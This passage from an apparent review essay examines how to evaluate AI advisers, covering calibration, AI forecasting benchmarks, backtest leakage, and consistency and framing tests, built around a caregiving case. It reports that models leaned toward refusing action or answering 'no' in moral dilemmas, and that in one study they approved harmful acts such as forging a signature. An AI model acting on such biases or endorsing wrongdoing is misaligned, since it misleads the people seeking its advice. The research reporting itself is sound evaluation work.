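
In the main experiment, Wang used each model's earlier answers to identify its weak subjects, then gave it tasks that each drew on two subjects. Wang measured how often a model went ahead without help in a weak subject and got the answer wrong. This happened in 60.0% of cases when models had no information about themselves, and in 60.5% when Wang showed them their own scores. Adding an instruction on how to use the scores reduced the rate to 51.4%. When an outside system decided which parts to hand over, the rate fell to 14.3%.

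Wang concludes that developers should control models from outside instead of trying to improve their self-knowledge. But the instruction helped somewhat, and much of the final drop follows from the design, because the measure counts only failures in weak subjects, which are the subjects the outside system took away from the model. The model would not have failed about 39% of the tasks that system handed over. The benefit also depends on who takes over the tasks. With helpers who were right half the time, the share of tasks completed correctly rose from 37.3% to 47.5%.

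In a comparison in the paper's appendix, handing over the roughly 48% of task parts on which models were least confident cut failures in weak subjects by about 50%. Handing over the same number at random would have cut them by nearly as much, so on these tasks the models' confidence was almost useless for deciding when to ask for help.

### Calibration as a measure of humility

All the main accounts of wisdom include recognizing the limits of one's knowledge. Calibration tests this by comparing a model's stated confidence with what happens, rather than by judging its wording. The consoling answer in the caregiving case admits uncertainty about the coming year, then promises the woman peace. A researcher could ask the model how likely people in her position are to be content a year later, then check with a thousand of them. If the model said 99% and only 60% were content, it would be overconfident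 even though its answer sounded humble.

But calibration applies only where someone can check the answer. A researcher can find out whether the father managed on three hours of help and whether another county post came up, but not whether the woman's pension was worth more than his peace of mind. Johnson and colleagues distinguish checking one's reasoning on tasks with clear standards of accuracy from coordinating viewpoints that may not be comparable, and only the second is part of perspectival metacognition. Where nobody can list the possible outcomes, the humble response may be to refuse to give a probability, which can't be scored for calibration.

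Good calibration on trivia also doesn't imply good calibration on life problems. The models tested by Michael and colleagues were underconfident on some subjects and overconfident on others. GPT-5.6 Sol was overconfident by about 16 percentage points on documents, and its Ultra version by about 51 on mathematical problems. Liu and colleagues report early evidence that a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones better in some subjects than in others. To learn whether a model is calibrated about families, a researcher would have to score its predictions about families. The life-table test concerns people's lives, but a model can pass it by knowing the statistics.

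### Calibration without knowledge

A forecaster can be calibrated while knowing nothing about the subject. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that some forecasting method is well calibrated on any sequence of yes-or-no outcomes, as *Stronger Calibration Lower Bounds via Sidestepping* (2020) explains. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (2026) describes the problem as a game. Each day a forecaster announces a probability of rain while an adversary decides whether it will rain. Both can see everything that happened on earlier days. The forecaster may pick her number partly at random, and the adversary can't see it before he decides.

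Without that randomness she would lose, because the adversary could work out her forecast, make it rain whenever she was about to say less than 50%, and keep it dry otherwise. A proof by Sergiu Hart shows why she can win with it. If she knew the adversary's method, including the odds whenever he left the choice to chance, she could announce the true chance of rain each day, rounded to the nearest per cent or so, and in the long run she would be nearly calibrated. She therefore has a good reply to every method he might use. The minimax theorem, a basic result about games in which one side's loss is the other's gain, implies that she also has a single randomized method that does as well against all of them, even if she knows nothing about his method or the weather.

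The forecaster's total calibration error grows no faster than the number of forecasts to the power of two thirds. Ignoring a constant factor, the average error is at most 0.1 per forecast after 1,000 forecasts and 0.01 after a million. A program could use the same method to forecast stroke recoveries using only whether earlier patients had recovered.

The method requires the result of each forecast before the next one, and a chatbot that advises strangers rarely learns what happened to them. The theorem therefore isn't evidence that any existing model became calibrated this way. But a developer can make a similar correction. If the claims a model makes with 95% confidence come true 80% of the time, software can show users 80% instead. This makes the model calibrated on such claims without improving its understanding.

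To answer Foster and Vohra, researchers must score resolution as well. If half of the patients recover and the program can't tell which ones will, it will end up predicting about 50% for everyone, with a resolution near zero and a Brier score near 0.25. *Predictions as statements and decisions* calls constant forecasts of one half "well calibrated but rather poor". Replacing 95% with 80% improves the Brier score from 0.1825 to 0.16 but leaves resolution at 0.09, so anyone who checks the score's three parts can see that the change adds no new knowledge.

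Vovk, in *Non-asymptotic calibration and resolution*, complicates this reply with an algorithm that is guaranteed to achieve both calibration and resolution, again without assumptions about how the outcomes arise. But he uses "resolution" differently, to mean that forecasts are also right on average among cases with similar data, such as widowers in their seventies who cannot yet dress themselves. If the data contain nothing relevant to recovery, such an algorithm can meet this condition and still give nearly everyone the same forecast. High resolution in the Brier sense still shows that the forecaster had information that distinguished one patient from another.

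Scoring resolution makes humility harder to measure, because resolution rewards knowledge of the subject. A model that knows nothing about strokes and always says 50% is exactly as unsure as it should be, yet its Brier score is worse than that of the informed model that exaggerates. Miscalibration alone is a closer measure of humility, though the full score better reflects usefulness.

Liu and colleagues favour measures of how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, relative to how well it should given the model's ability at the task. These measures come closer to isolating self-knowledge. However, they require questions with right answers, and usually a fixed set of options, so a researcher could use them on the woman's question about leave but not on her question about whether to resign.

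## Forecasting accuracy as evidence of good judgment

A forecaster who knows nothing can become calibrated, but she cannot tell which stroke patients will recover. Forecasting tests measure both calibration and the ability to tell which events will happen, usually with the Brier score. They appeal to people who want a checkable proxy for judgment because forecasts can be compared with what happens. Warm prose can raise a rating of advice, but it doesn't make a forecast more accurate. Researchers can also ask about events that haven't happened yet, so no model can have read the answers in training. Metaculus (2026), which runs a forecasting website, cites this as an advantage of FutureEval, its test of AI forecasters.

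### What accurate human forecasters are like

The case for treating forecasting accuracy as a sign of good judgment comes mainly from research on people. From 2011 to 2015 the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran the Good Judgment Project, in which thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for world events such as elections and treaties. Tetlock and Mellers called the most accurate volunteers superforecasters. The Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues, which found that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead.

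Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues also found that more accurate forecasters tended to score higher on a questionnaire about actively open-minded thinking, which covers, for example, whether people should consider evidence against their own beliefs. These forecasters also revised their forecasts often and in small steps, moving perhaps from 40% to 44% on a piece of news where others might jump to 70% or ignore it. Both habits resemble perspectival metacognition, since they involve looking for what one has missed and recognizing that a single piece of evidence seldom settles a question.

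The link with open-mindedness was modest, though. Frequent revision partly reflects effort, because someone who checks a question every day sees more news. Accurate forecasters also did better on intelligence tests. Still, forecasting skill isn't just subject knowledge. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared superforecasters with experts on subjects such as pandemics and nuclear war. The two groups were about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

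### AI forecasters in late 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs ForecastBench, a test that Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2024) introduced when the best models still trailed superforecasters. Half of the 500 questions in each round come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and similar forecasting sites. Software generates the other half from databases of information such as economic statistics and share prices.

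In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, and uses one model to combine forecasts from several others. AI systems had matched superforecasters on the benchmark's database questions in May. In July, Cassi's system became the first to rank above them on the market questions, which the institute considers a better test of human-like skill because they often concern novel, one-off events.

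According to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's data, the human forecasts in this comparison come from 39 superforecasters who answered one set of questions in July 2024, and only 57 of their market questions had resolved by August 2026. The institute adjusts statistically for the difficulty of later questions and concedes that this adjustment grows less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the comparison measures improving models against a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute itself planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

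Metaculus compares bots with current human forecasters. In its tournament in early 2026, 173 automated forecasting bots answered 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March. Just over half were yes-or-no questions, and the rest asked for a number or a choice from a list. Ten Pros, whom Metaculus selects for their track records, answered 99 of the same questions. The Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it, while the bots had 90 minutes. Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them.

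For each question, Metaculus compares the probabilities that the Pros and a team of the ten best bots gave to the outcome that occurred. The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability to the Pros'. If the bots gave an event 50%, the Pros gave it 60% and it happened, the bots score −18. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros |
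|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The Pros' lead was statistically clear in three of the first four seasons but in neither 2026 season. The Pros still had an edge as individuals. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that four of the ten beat every bot in the summer tournament.

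In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest between people and machines, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond the passengers of a ship. Hindustan Times reports that the winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours on it and beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. It also notes that the human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best forecasters and that the cup covers only about four months.

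These results show that AI systems can forecast about as well as very good human forecasters on questions of this kind, but not that they share those people's habits of thought. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, argues that people often use judgment in place of analysis that would take them too long. An AI system can do that analysis. For example, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another.

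Some of the good habits also come from instructions. Metaculus prompts its own bots to describe one way the answer could turn out to be yes and one way it could be no, and to remember that the world usually changes slowly. A model that considers the opposite case when instructed to may not do so when a worried daughter writes to it without that instruction.

### How forecasting tests mislead

Waiting for events to happen takes months, so developers often use backtests, in which a model forecasts past events as if it didn't know the outcome. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) explains how the answers leak. One way is through search engines, even when the researcher restricts results to earlier dates. In one example, a search returned an article on how the Electoral College works. The article didn't mention the events of 6 January 2021, but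 it was relevant to the query only because of them, so its ranking revealed them.

The choice of questions can also reveal the answer. Suppose a researcher in 2026 uses news reports to write questions about how companies would do in 2025. A company that closed in 2024 will appear in few reports from 2025, so she'll probably write no questions about it. A model can use this pattern to infer that any company she asks about survived, which a forecaster in 2024 could not have known. Giving the model only web pages saved before the event would block the search engine leak but not this one. Asking about events that haven't happened yet avoids both leaks.

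Live tests can still reward luck, because many questions may depend on the same event. Suppose 20 tournament questions about oil prices, shipping and inflation all resolve yes if a strait reopens and no if it doesn't. The chance of reopening is 60%. A forecaster who says 60% on every question has an expected Brier score of 0.24, and one who says 90% has a worse expected score of 0.33. But if the strait reopens, the bold forecaster scores 0.01 on every question and the careful one scores 0.16. The bold forecaster beats the careful one 60% of the time despite forecasting less well. Metaculus adjusts the weights of some linked questions for this reason. Winning a single tournament is weak evidence of skill unless the questions were largely independent.

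A system can also do well by copying the market price. For each market question on ForecastBench, forecasters see this price, which is roughly the crowd's probability. *The Copier Line* uses the benchmark's index, where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. Submitting the price unchanged would score about 70.9. In August 2026 the superforecasters were at 75.6 and Cassi's system at 76.6, so both seem to have improved on the price. But of 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the price they had seen. None did significantly better after correction for the number of tests, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters both did when Dominus tested them individually.

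ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without a market price, barely better than always forecasting 50%, and 68.1 with one. Dominus can't tell from these scores how any system arrived at its forecasts, since a forecast close to the market price may come from independent research. The scores still matter for advice, because there is no market price for what will happen in someone's family.

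### From good forecasts to wise advice

Someone who takes forecasting accuracy as evidence of wise judgment could argue like this:

1. Some AI systems forecast public events very well.
2. A system that does so can also forecast events in a user's life.
3. It can forecast what would happen under each option open to the user.
4. An adviser who knows what each option would probably lead to knows what to recommend.

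The conclusion is that such a system gives wise advice. The results above support the first premise for events over the next few months, but they mostly concern specialized systems. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that ordinary chatbots are about six months behind. In the spring Metaculus tournament, the best bot using a single model with a standard prompt came 18th of 173.

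Whether forecasting skill carries over to private life depends on the question. In the caregiving case, the woman's father resembles many other stroke patients, so a forecaster could start from how often men of 76 who cannot dress or cook five weeks after a stroke later manage on three hours of help a day, and then adjust for what the ward staff say about him. Her brother is much harder to forecast. The model has only a few lines about him, all from the woman, who suspects his motives, and no database records how often brothers who have fallen out with their fathers will send $600 a month. A sensible forecaster would put the probability that he will send the money near 50% and suggest phoning him to ask. The practical answer suggested asking him for money but made no forecast.

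Current tests provide little evidence about such questions. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on another forecasting system, criticizes the live benchmarks for including questions on chess players' ratings and podcast rankings. As with calibration, a test would have to use events in people's own lives.

### Forecasts that depend on a choice

An adviser needs to know what will happen if the woman resigns and what will happen if she doesn't. Astral Codex Ten reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such conditional questions about a year before the post, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts consulted for the post thought that AI systems were still worse at conditional questions than top superforecasters, and wouldn't guess how the systems compared with an average smart person.

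Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead a daughter who is deciding whether to resign after her father's stroke. Suppose 200 fathers have had strokes, 100 mild and 100 severe. Whatever their daughters do, 80% of the fathers with mild strokes recover well, and 30% of those with severe strokes do. Because severe strokes are more alarming, 20 daughters resign in the mild cases and 60 in the severe ones.

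Among the 80 fathers whose daughters resign, 34 recover, or about 43%. Among the other 120, 76 recover, or about 63%. A forecaster who doesn't know how severe a stroke was would be right to give a father a 43% chance of recovery if his daughter resigns and a 63% chance if she doesn't. Someone who read these numbers as advice would conclude that resigning harms the father, but in this example it has no effect on his recovery.

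The remedy is to compare fathers who are alike in severity, age, money and other ways, and differ only in their daughter's choice. Astral Codex Ten points out that people can't work through a thousand combinations of such facts, but an AI system can do it cheaply. At least one company tries something similar, though no study has measured how well it works.

Checking the result is difficult because the woman will either resign or not, and nobody will see what the other choice would have led to. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens. This could show whether models confuse the effects of a choice with the circumstances that lead to it, but not how well they would do on questions about families.

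### Decades and rare events

The woman is 47, and resigning would affect her pension for the rest of her life. Forecasting tests rarely cover periods that long. The Metaculus tournaments last a few months, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the resolved questions on ForecastBench skew towards the shortest horizons.

AI systems readily make longer-range forecasts. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a system took five minutes to estimate a 7% chance that Americans' rate of respiratory infections would halve by 2040. Its reasons were plausible, including the large number of viruses that cause colds. But nobody can score the forecast until 2040, and its makers will have replaced the system many times by then. A forecaster at the start-up Mantic told Hindustan Times that human judgment still has an edge when forecasting years ahead,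 although AI forecasters haven't existed long enough to test this rigorously.

Rare events are hard to score even over short periods. Suppose a father living alone after a stroke has a 1% chance of a serious fall in a given month. A model that forecasts 1% has an expected Brier score of 0.0099, and one that always forecasts 0% has an expected score of 0.01. The scores are almost the same, although the second forecast wrongly implies that there is no need to plan for a fall. A logarithmic score, which Metaculus uses, gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of 0% if the fall happens. It still takes many cases to distinguish a model that forecasts 1% from one that forecasts 2%, because the expected number of falls among 100 such fathers is one under the first forecast and two under the second.

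A single surprise is hard to interpret, as recent predictions about AI show. The blog Astral Codex Ten says top forecasters failed when, in the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of a set of famous unsolved math problems, that year. But things with a 5% chance should happen one time in 20. The blog also reports that top forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. This is better evidence of a real error, although some experts treat these misses as one large mistake because they are so closely related.

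### What the daughter owes and which questions matter

Even perfect forecasts for every option would not settle the woman's decision. She might learn that if she resigns, her father will almost certainly be calmer and she will probably never have a comparable job again, and that if she keeps the job and pays for help, he may be frightened for the first month and then get used to it. She would still have to judge what she owes him, and whether he released her from that obligation when he said, before the stroke, that his children should never give up work for him.

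A defender of forecasting could answer that her satisfaction is also predictable. A model could estimate how likely she is to be content in five years under each option and recommend the one with the higher probability. This would help her, since people often misjudge how they will feel. But it leaves out her father's interests, and if the model adds them, it has to decide how much weight to give each person's. She might also be content after neglecting him, which would not make the neglect right.

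Forecasting tests supply the questions. Someone at Metaculus writes down exactly what will count as yes, and the bots estimate the probability. A woman deciding whether to resign who doesn't know that her employer grants unpaid leave won't ask how likely it is to approve three months. An excellent forecaster who answered only her question about resigning could miss her most useful option.

Models may improve at this. The co-founder of Mantic told The Straits Times that the most advanced models can also formulate their own questions about the future (*Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*). A researcher could test this by giving a model the woman's message without mentioning leave, asking it to list the ten questions most worth answering, and checking whether leave was among them. That would measure whether a model identifies practical options, but people would still need to judge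 whether it had identified what mattered to the family.

The strongest reply to these doubts is that most bad advice gets the consequences wrong. People who ruin their lives usually do it by counting on a new job or a brother's help that never comes, not by giving a pension slightly the wrong weight. The consoling answer to the woman makes this kind of mistake. A good forecaster wouldn't have reassured her about rebuilding her career, which is a bad forecast for someone in her field, or promised that she will find peace.

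The reply doesn't cover all of that answer's faults. The answer also didn't mention leave or ask what her father wants, and neither omission involves a false prediction. The reply also doesn't cover advice that is wrong despite a correct forecast. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, models often approved of harmful acts such as forging a supervisor's signature. A model could correctly predict that nobody would notice the forgery, and its approval would still be bad advice.

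A researcher could measure how often advice is bad for reasons other than poor forecasting. The study would collect several hundred answers that experienced advisers had judged bad, replace every false or overconfident prediction with an accurate one, revise any recommendation that depended on it, and have a new panel judge the results. If nearly all the revised answers were acceptable, poor forecasting would explain most bad advice, and a low forecasting score would be a good warning of it. If half were still bad, a model could top every forecasting leaderboard and still often give bad advice.

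## Consistency when the same question is put differently

A researcher can test a model's consistency by asking it the same question in two ways and comparing the answers. She doesn't have to wait for events, as she would to score a forecast, or find competent raters, as she would to score advice. The test works even for questions no forecast can settle, such as what the woman in the caregiving case owes her father. If the model tells the woman to resign when she describes the choice one way and to stay when she describes it another way, at least one of the answers looks suspect, even if nobody knows which.

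Researchers look for invariance and coherence. Invariance means that irrelevant changes to a question don't alter the verdict. The usual measure is the flip rate, the share of cases in which an irrelevant rewording changes the verdict. Coherence means that judgments on different questions fit one another. For example, a model shouldn't rate the father as more likely to dress and cook without help than to dress without help.

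The best-known failure of invariance was found in people. In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked participants to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group could save 200 people for certain, or take a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In that group, 72% chose the certain option. Another group read that 400 people would die for certain under one programme, while the other gave a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of them chose the certain option, although both groups were offered the same two programmes.

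### Selling both sides of a bet

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.60 that the father will manage on three hours of help a day and, in a separate conversation, 0.55 that he won't. If each probability is the price of a ticket that pays $1 if its claim comes true, a bettor who sells both tickets collects $1.15. Exactly one claim will come true, so she pays out $1 and keeps $0.15 either way.

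Incoherence also makes forecasts less accurate. Subtracting 0.075 from each forecast gives 0.525 and 0.475, which add up to 1. If the father manages, the total squared error is 0.4625 for the original forecasts and 0.45125 for the corrected ones. If he doesn't, the totals are 0.5625 and 0.55125. The corrected pair's error is 0.01125 lower either way, so the researcher knows before the outcome that the original pair was worse, though she still doesn't know whether his real chance is nearer 50% or 90%.

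Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed such tests for decisions that nobody can grade. If a model's answers break a rule that the true answers must obey, at least one answer is wrong. They asked GPT-4 for forecasts of events years away. Its probabilities for an event and its opposite should have added up to 1, but the total was off by more than 0.2 in 10.9% of cases. Its forecasts for rewordings of the same question differed by more than 0.2 in 12.5% of cases. It failed 58.8% of checks on conditional probabilities, partly because the scoring took the square root of the error, so a discrepancy of just over 0.04 counted as a failure. They also asked GPT-3.5 to decide on bail for 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases it refused bail to a suspect but granted it after the researchers made the criminal record worse.

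*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) turns the bet into a general measure of inconsistency. It treats a model's forecasts as prices in an automated market, where each trade moves the price, and calculates the largest profit a bettor could guarantee. Because the prices move against the bettor, forecasts of 0.60 and 0.55 for an event and its opposite score only about 0.02. The threshold for failing a check is 0.01, roughly the score for forecasts of 0.60 and 0.50. On questions from forecasting websites, OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed 58% of the checks on an event and its opposite and 56% of the checks on rewording.

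Paleka and colleagues also compared these scores with forecasting accuracy. The checks on conditional probabilities were the most informative. For example, if a model gives the father a 60% chance of managing and the woman a 90% chance of still having her job if he does, it should give both together a 54% chance. Across the forecasters tested, errors on this check correlated with the Brier score at 0.92 on one set of questions and 0.71 on another. The check on opposites correlated at 0.60 on the first set and −0.36 on the second, so it was not a useful guide to accuracy there. They note that better models tend to be both more accurate and more consistent, which accounts for part of the correlation.

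### Ways to vary the question

The table shows how a researcher could vary the caregiving case.

| Test | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | He has a 60% chance of managing on three hours of help a day | He has a 40% chance of not managing on three hours of help a day |
| Order | The list of options starts with resigning | The list ends with resigning |
| Yes-or-no form | Should I resign? | Should I keep my job? |
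| Acting or not acting | Should I hand in my notice? | I've handed in my notice. Should I withdraw it? |
| Language | She writes in English | She writes in Spanish |
| Narrator | The daughter describes the conflict | The brother describes it |

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, ran the rewording test on 240 invented decisions about health, money, careers and legal rights. They set the chance of a good outcome at 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%, and stated either that chance or the chance of failure. Seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, could recommend the action, advise against it or answer "uncertain". The recommendation changed with the wording in 32.4% of cases, but switched between yes and no in only 0.63%. In the most common change, a model answered "uncertain" when given the chance of success and advised against the action when given the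 chance of failure. GPT-5 changed its recommendation in 33.4% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini did so in 63.3%.

If this carries over to the caregiving case, a model would rarely give opposite advice about resigning under the two wordings. But the wording could still affect whether it tells the woman "don't" or "it's hard to say", and she might act on the first and not the second. A simple partial remedy is to put the probabilities into a standard form, which cut the changes from 34.2% to 6.7%.

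Order and labels can also affect models' answers. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral verdicts shifted when they replaced "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral views, which rested on a single format, don't hold up. Schwitzgebel and Cushman had found that order sways philosophers too, but nobody has reported that labels do.

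*Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) tested models such as Llama 3 on dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare, and found that the same model's preferences varied with the language of the question. A wise adviser might have some reason to take language into account, since a woman who writes in Spanish may come from a family with particular expectations of daughters. But language is a poor guide to a family's expectations, and the adviser could ask her about them.

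Telling a conflict from the other party's side is the test closest to everyday advice, but researchers have done little with it. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) cites audits in which small alterations, including to the point of view of the answers, changed the results. A medical study, *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations*, comes closer to this test. It presented ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude with cases of brain aneurysm, a bulge in an artery that may burst, some described by a clinician and others by the patient. Depending on the model and the change, 78% to 97% of recommendations stayed the same. When a calm patient told the story instead of the clinician, 20 recommendations moved towards a specialist panel's decision and 18 moved away from it. When the patient also sounded anxious, 10 moved towards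 it and 18 moved away.

### Saying no and doing nothing

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, used the yes-or-no test to compare four models from 2024 with a representative sample of 285 Americans. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, describes their four studies. In the first, people and models answered 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow an assisted suicide, and nine problems that set self-interest against the good of a group. In the dilemmas, the models favoured inaction more than people did, whether or not acting would break a moral rule. They also tended to answer "no", so rephrasing a question could reverse their advice. Rewording changed people's answers much less.

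Both tendencies persisted when Cheung and colleagues rewrote the dilemmas and when they used everyday conflicts posted on Reddit. In the last study, the version of Llama 3.1 that its developers had tuned to be a chatbot showed both biases strongly, and the version without that tuning did not.

Omission bias, the preference for inaction, needs a careful test because inaction is sometimes right. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) adapts a design from Cheung and colleagues that presents each dilemma in two versions, where doing nothing leads to opposite outcomes. For example, in one version a friend will put down a badly injured deer only if you ask him to, and in the other he will do it unless you stop him. Someone who thinks the deer should die answers "yes" to asking him and "no" to stopping him, and someone who thinks it should live does the reverse. Lee and colleagues count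 a pair of answers as omission bias only if both are "no", since that combination lets the deer live in one version and die in the other.

Eight models answered 218 such pairs. The small Llama 3.1 model answered "no" to both versions in 49.1% of pairs, and the large one did so in 11.0%. Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in only 6.3%, but it chose to act in both versions in 22.7%, which is equally inconsistent. These rates overstate how often models fail on ordinary dilemmas, because the 218 pairs are ones on which simulated philosophers of different schools disagreed. Omission bias averaged about 30% on these pairs but 12% on a sample of the pairs the researchers had rejected.

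*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested ten newer models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families on twenty dilemmas, at various reasoning levels. Huang points out that a model that answers "no" may be rejecting the proposal, favouring the word "no", or favouring whichever answer comes last. To separate these causes, Huang asked both whether the model approved of a course of action and whether it opposed it, reversed the order of the answers, and replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B.

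He scored each pull from −1 to 1. On the ordinary comparison of "approve" and "oppose" questions, a model that always said "no" would score −1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning scored −0.91, with −0.70 coming from the word and −0.21 from its position. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning scored only −0.08, so it would pass an ordinary test. But with neutral labels, it leaned towards the affirmative verdict by 0.42, whichever course that verdict favoured.

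Reasoning changed these pulls but did not reliably remove them. All 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting showed at least one pull statistically distinguishable from zero, though that is a weak standard when so many pulls are measured. With maximum reasoning, Claude Opus 5 had only small pulls. The pulls also depend heavily on the format. When models stated a decision in their own words and another model recorded it, the median correlation between the recorded decisions and the views the models expressed on rating scales was 0.87. An adviser that writes the woman a few paragraphs may therefore be more consistent than its yes-or-no answers suggest.

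### How much of a flip rate is noise

Chatbots normally generate text partly at random, so a model may give different answers to the same question. A researcher who rewords a question once and gets a different answer can't tell whether the new wording caused the change.

Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) measured this noise in *Unstable Intelligence*. They took 719 hypotheses from business research articles and asked ChatGPT ten times, in identical words, whether each was true. The 2025 version, GPT-5 mini, was right all ten times on 72.9% of the hypotheses, wrong all ten times on 13.9%, and gave mixed answers on the other 13.2%. Cicek told HealthDay (2026) that in several cases it answered true five times and false five times. The paper emphasizes that more than a quarter of the hypotheses got at least one wrong answer, but about half of those got the same wrong answer every time, so they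 show error rather than inconsistency.

These figures give a baseline for flip rates. If a hypothesis has a 9–1 split, two of its ten answers chosen at random differ 20% of the time. With a 5–5 split, they differ 56% of the time. Asking the same question twice would therefore produce different answers in between 2.6% and 7.3% of cases (13.2% × 0.20 and 13.2% × 0.556). A study that reworded such questions once and found a 5% flip rate would have no evidence that rewording changed the answers. But noise varies with the model, its settings and the difficulty of the question, so each study has to measure its own baseline.

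Suppose a researcher tells a model the caregiving case many times, sometimes as the daughter and sometimes as the brother, and asks whether the brother should send money. The model answers yes to the daughter 80% of the time and to the brother 35% of the time. An answer to the daughter and an answer to the brother will differ in 0.80 × 0.65 + 0.20 × 0.35 = 59% of pairs. Two answers to the daughter differ in 2 × 0.80 × 0.20 = 32% of pairs, and two answers to the brother differ in 45.5%. The average of these two rates, 38.75%, is the noise, and the flip rate between narrators exceeds it by 20.25 points.

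For yes-or-no answers, this excess equals the square of the difference between the two rates of saying yes, here 0.45². A change of narrator that shifted the rate by 10 percentage points would add one percentage point to the flip rate. Small framing effects are therefore easy to miss in a comparison of flip rates. Researchers do better to repeat each version many times and report the change in the rate of saying yes.

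Most of the effects above remain after such a comparison. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 identical questions four times, and randomness accounted for less than 20% of the large disagreements between rewordings. Zhang and colleagues repeated part of their experiment three times per question and found that models' answers differed far more between the two wordings than between repeats of the same wording. *Framing Matters* (2026) used a stricter baseline, which was how often answers flip when a question is reworded but its framing stays the same. Telling a story in value-laden terms raised the flip rate an average of 21 points above that baseline, while telling it more vividly did not raise it.

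The way researchers present a case can affect a model's answers more than the details they change. *Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026) had models choose which of two patients should receive medical care. Information relevant to caregiving moved GPT-5-mini's choices by 81 percentage points when the researchers presented versions of a case as a pair, but by 2.5 points when they presented each version independently. People who ask a chatbot for advice usually describe their situation once, so the independent figure is closer to what they would experience.

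The problem hardly appears in some tasks. *Much Ado about Prompting* had models, including GPT 5.4, classify text messages from experiments. When the models had full instructions, changing the format of the prompt made almost no significant difference. The woman's question leaves far more to interpret than full instructions for classifying a message do.

### Whether a wise adviser must be consistent

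The argument for requiring consistency is that two descriptions of the same situation should get the same verdict, so an adviser who gives different ones has made at least one mistake. This is hard to deny for probabilities, because the father can't have both a 60% chance of managing and a 55% chance of not managing. There are three objections to requiring it for advice.

The first is that both verdicts may be acceptable. If resigning and staying were about equally good, an adviser who recommended each half the time would never recommend a bad option. But the woman would want to know that the choice is close, and an adviser who knows this can tell her. If a model confidently tells her one day to resign and the next day to stay, it is overconfident both times, even if both choices are acceptable.

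Another objection is that a rewording may carry information. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, note that most people prefer a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate, although the rates are the same. They suggest that a doctor may choose the positive wording because of what the alternatives are, so the wording gives the patient a clue about them. The wording may carry information in the disease problem too. "200 people will be saved" doesn't quite mean that the other 400 will die, so a reader may take it to mean at least 200. When the woman asks "Should I resign?" and not "Should I keep my job?", she may be revealing which way she leans. In an experiment the wording reveals nothing, because the researcher chose it, but the model can't detect that.

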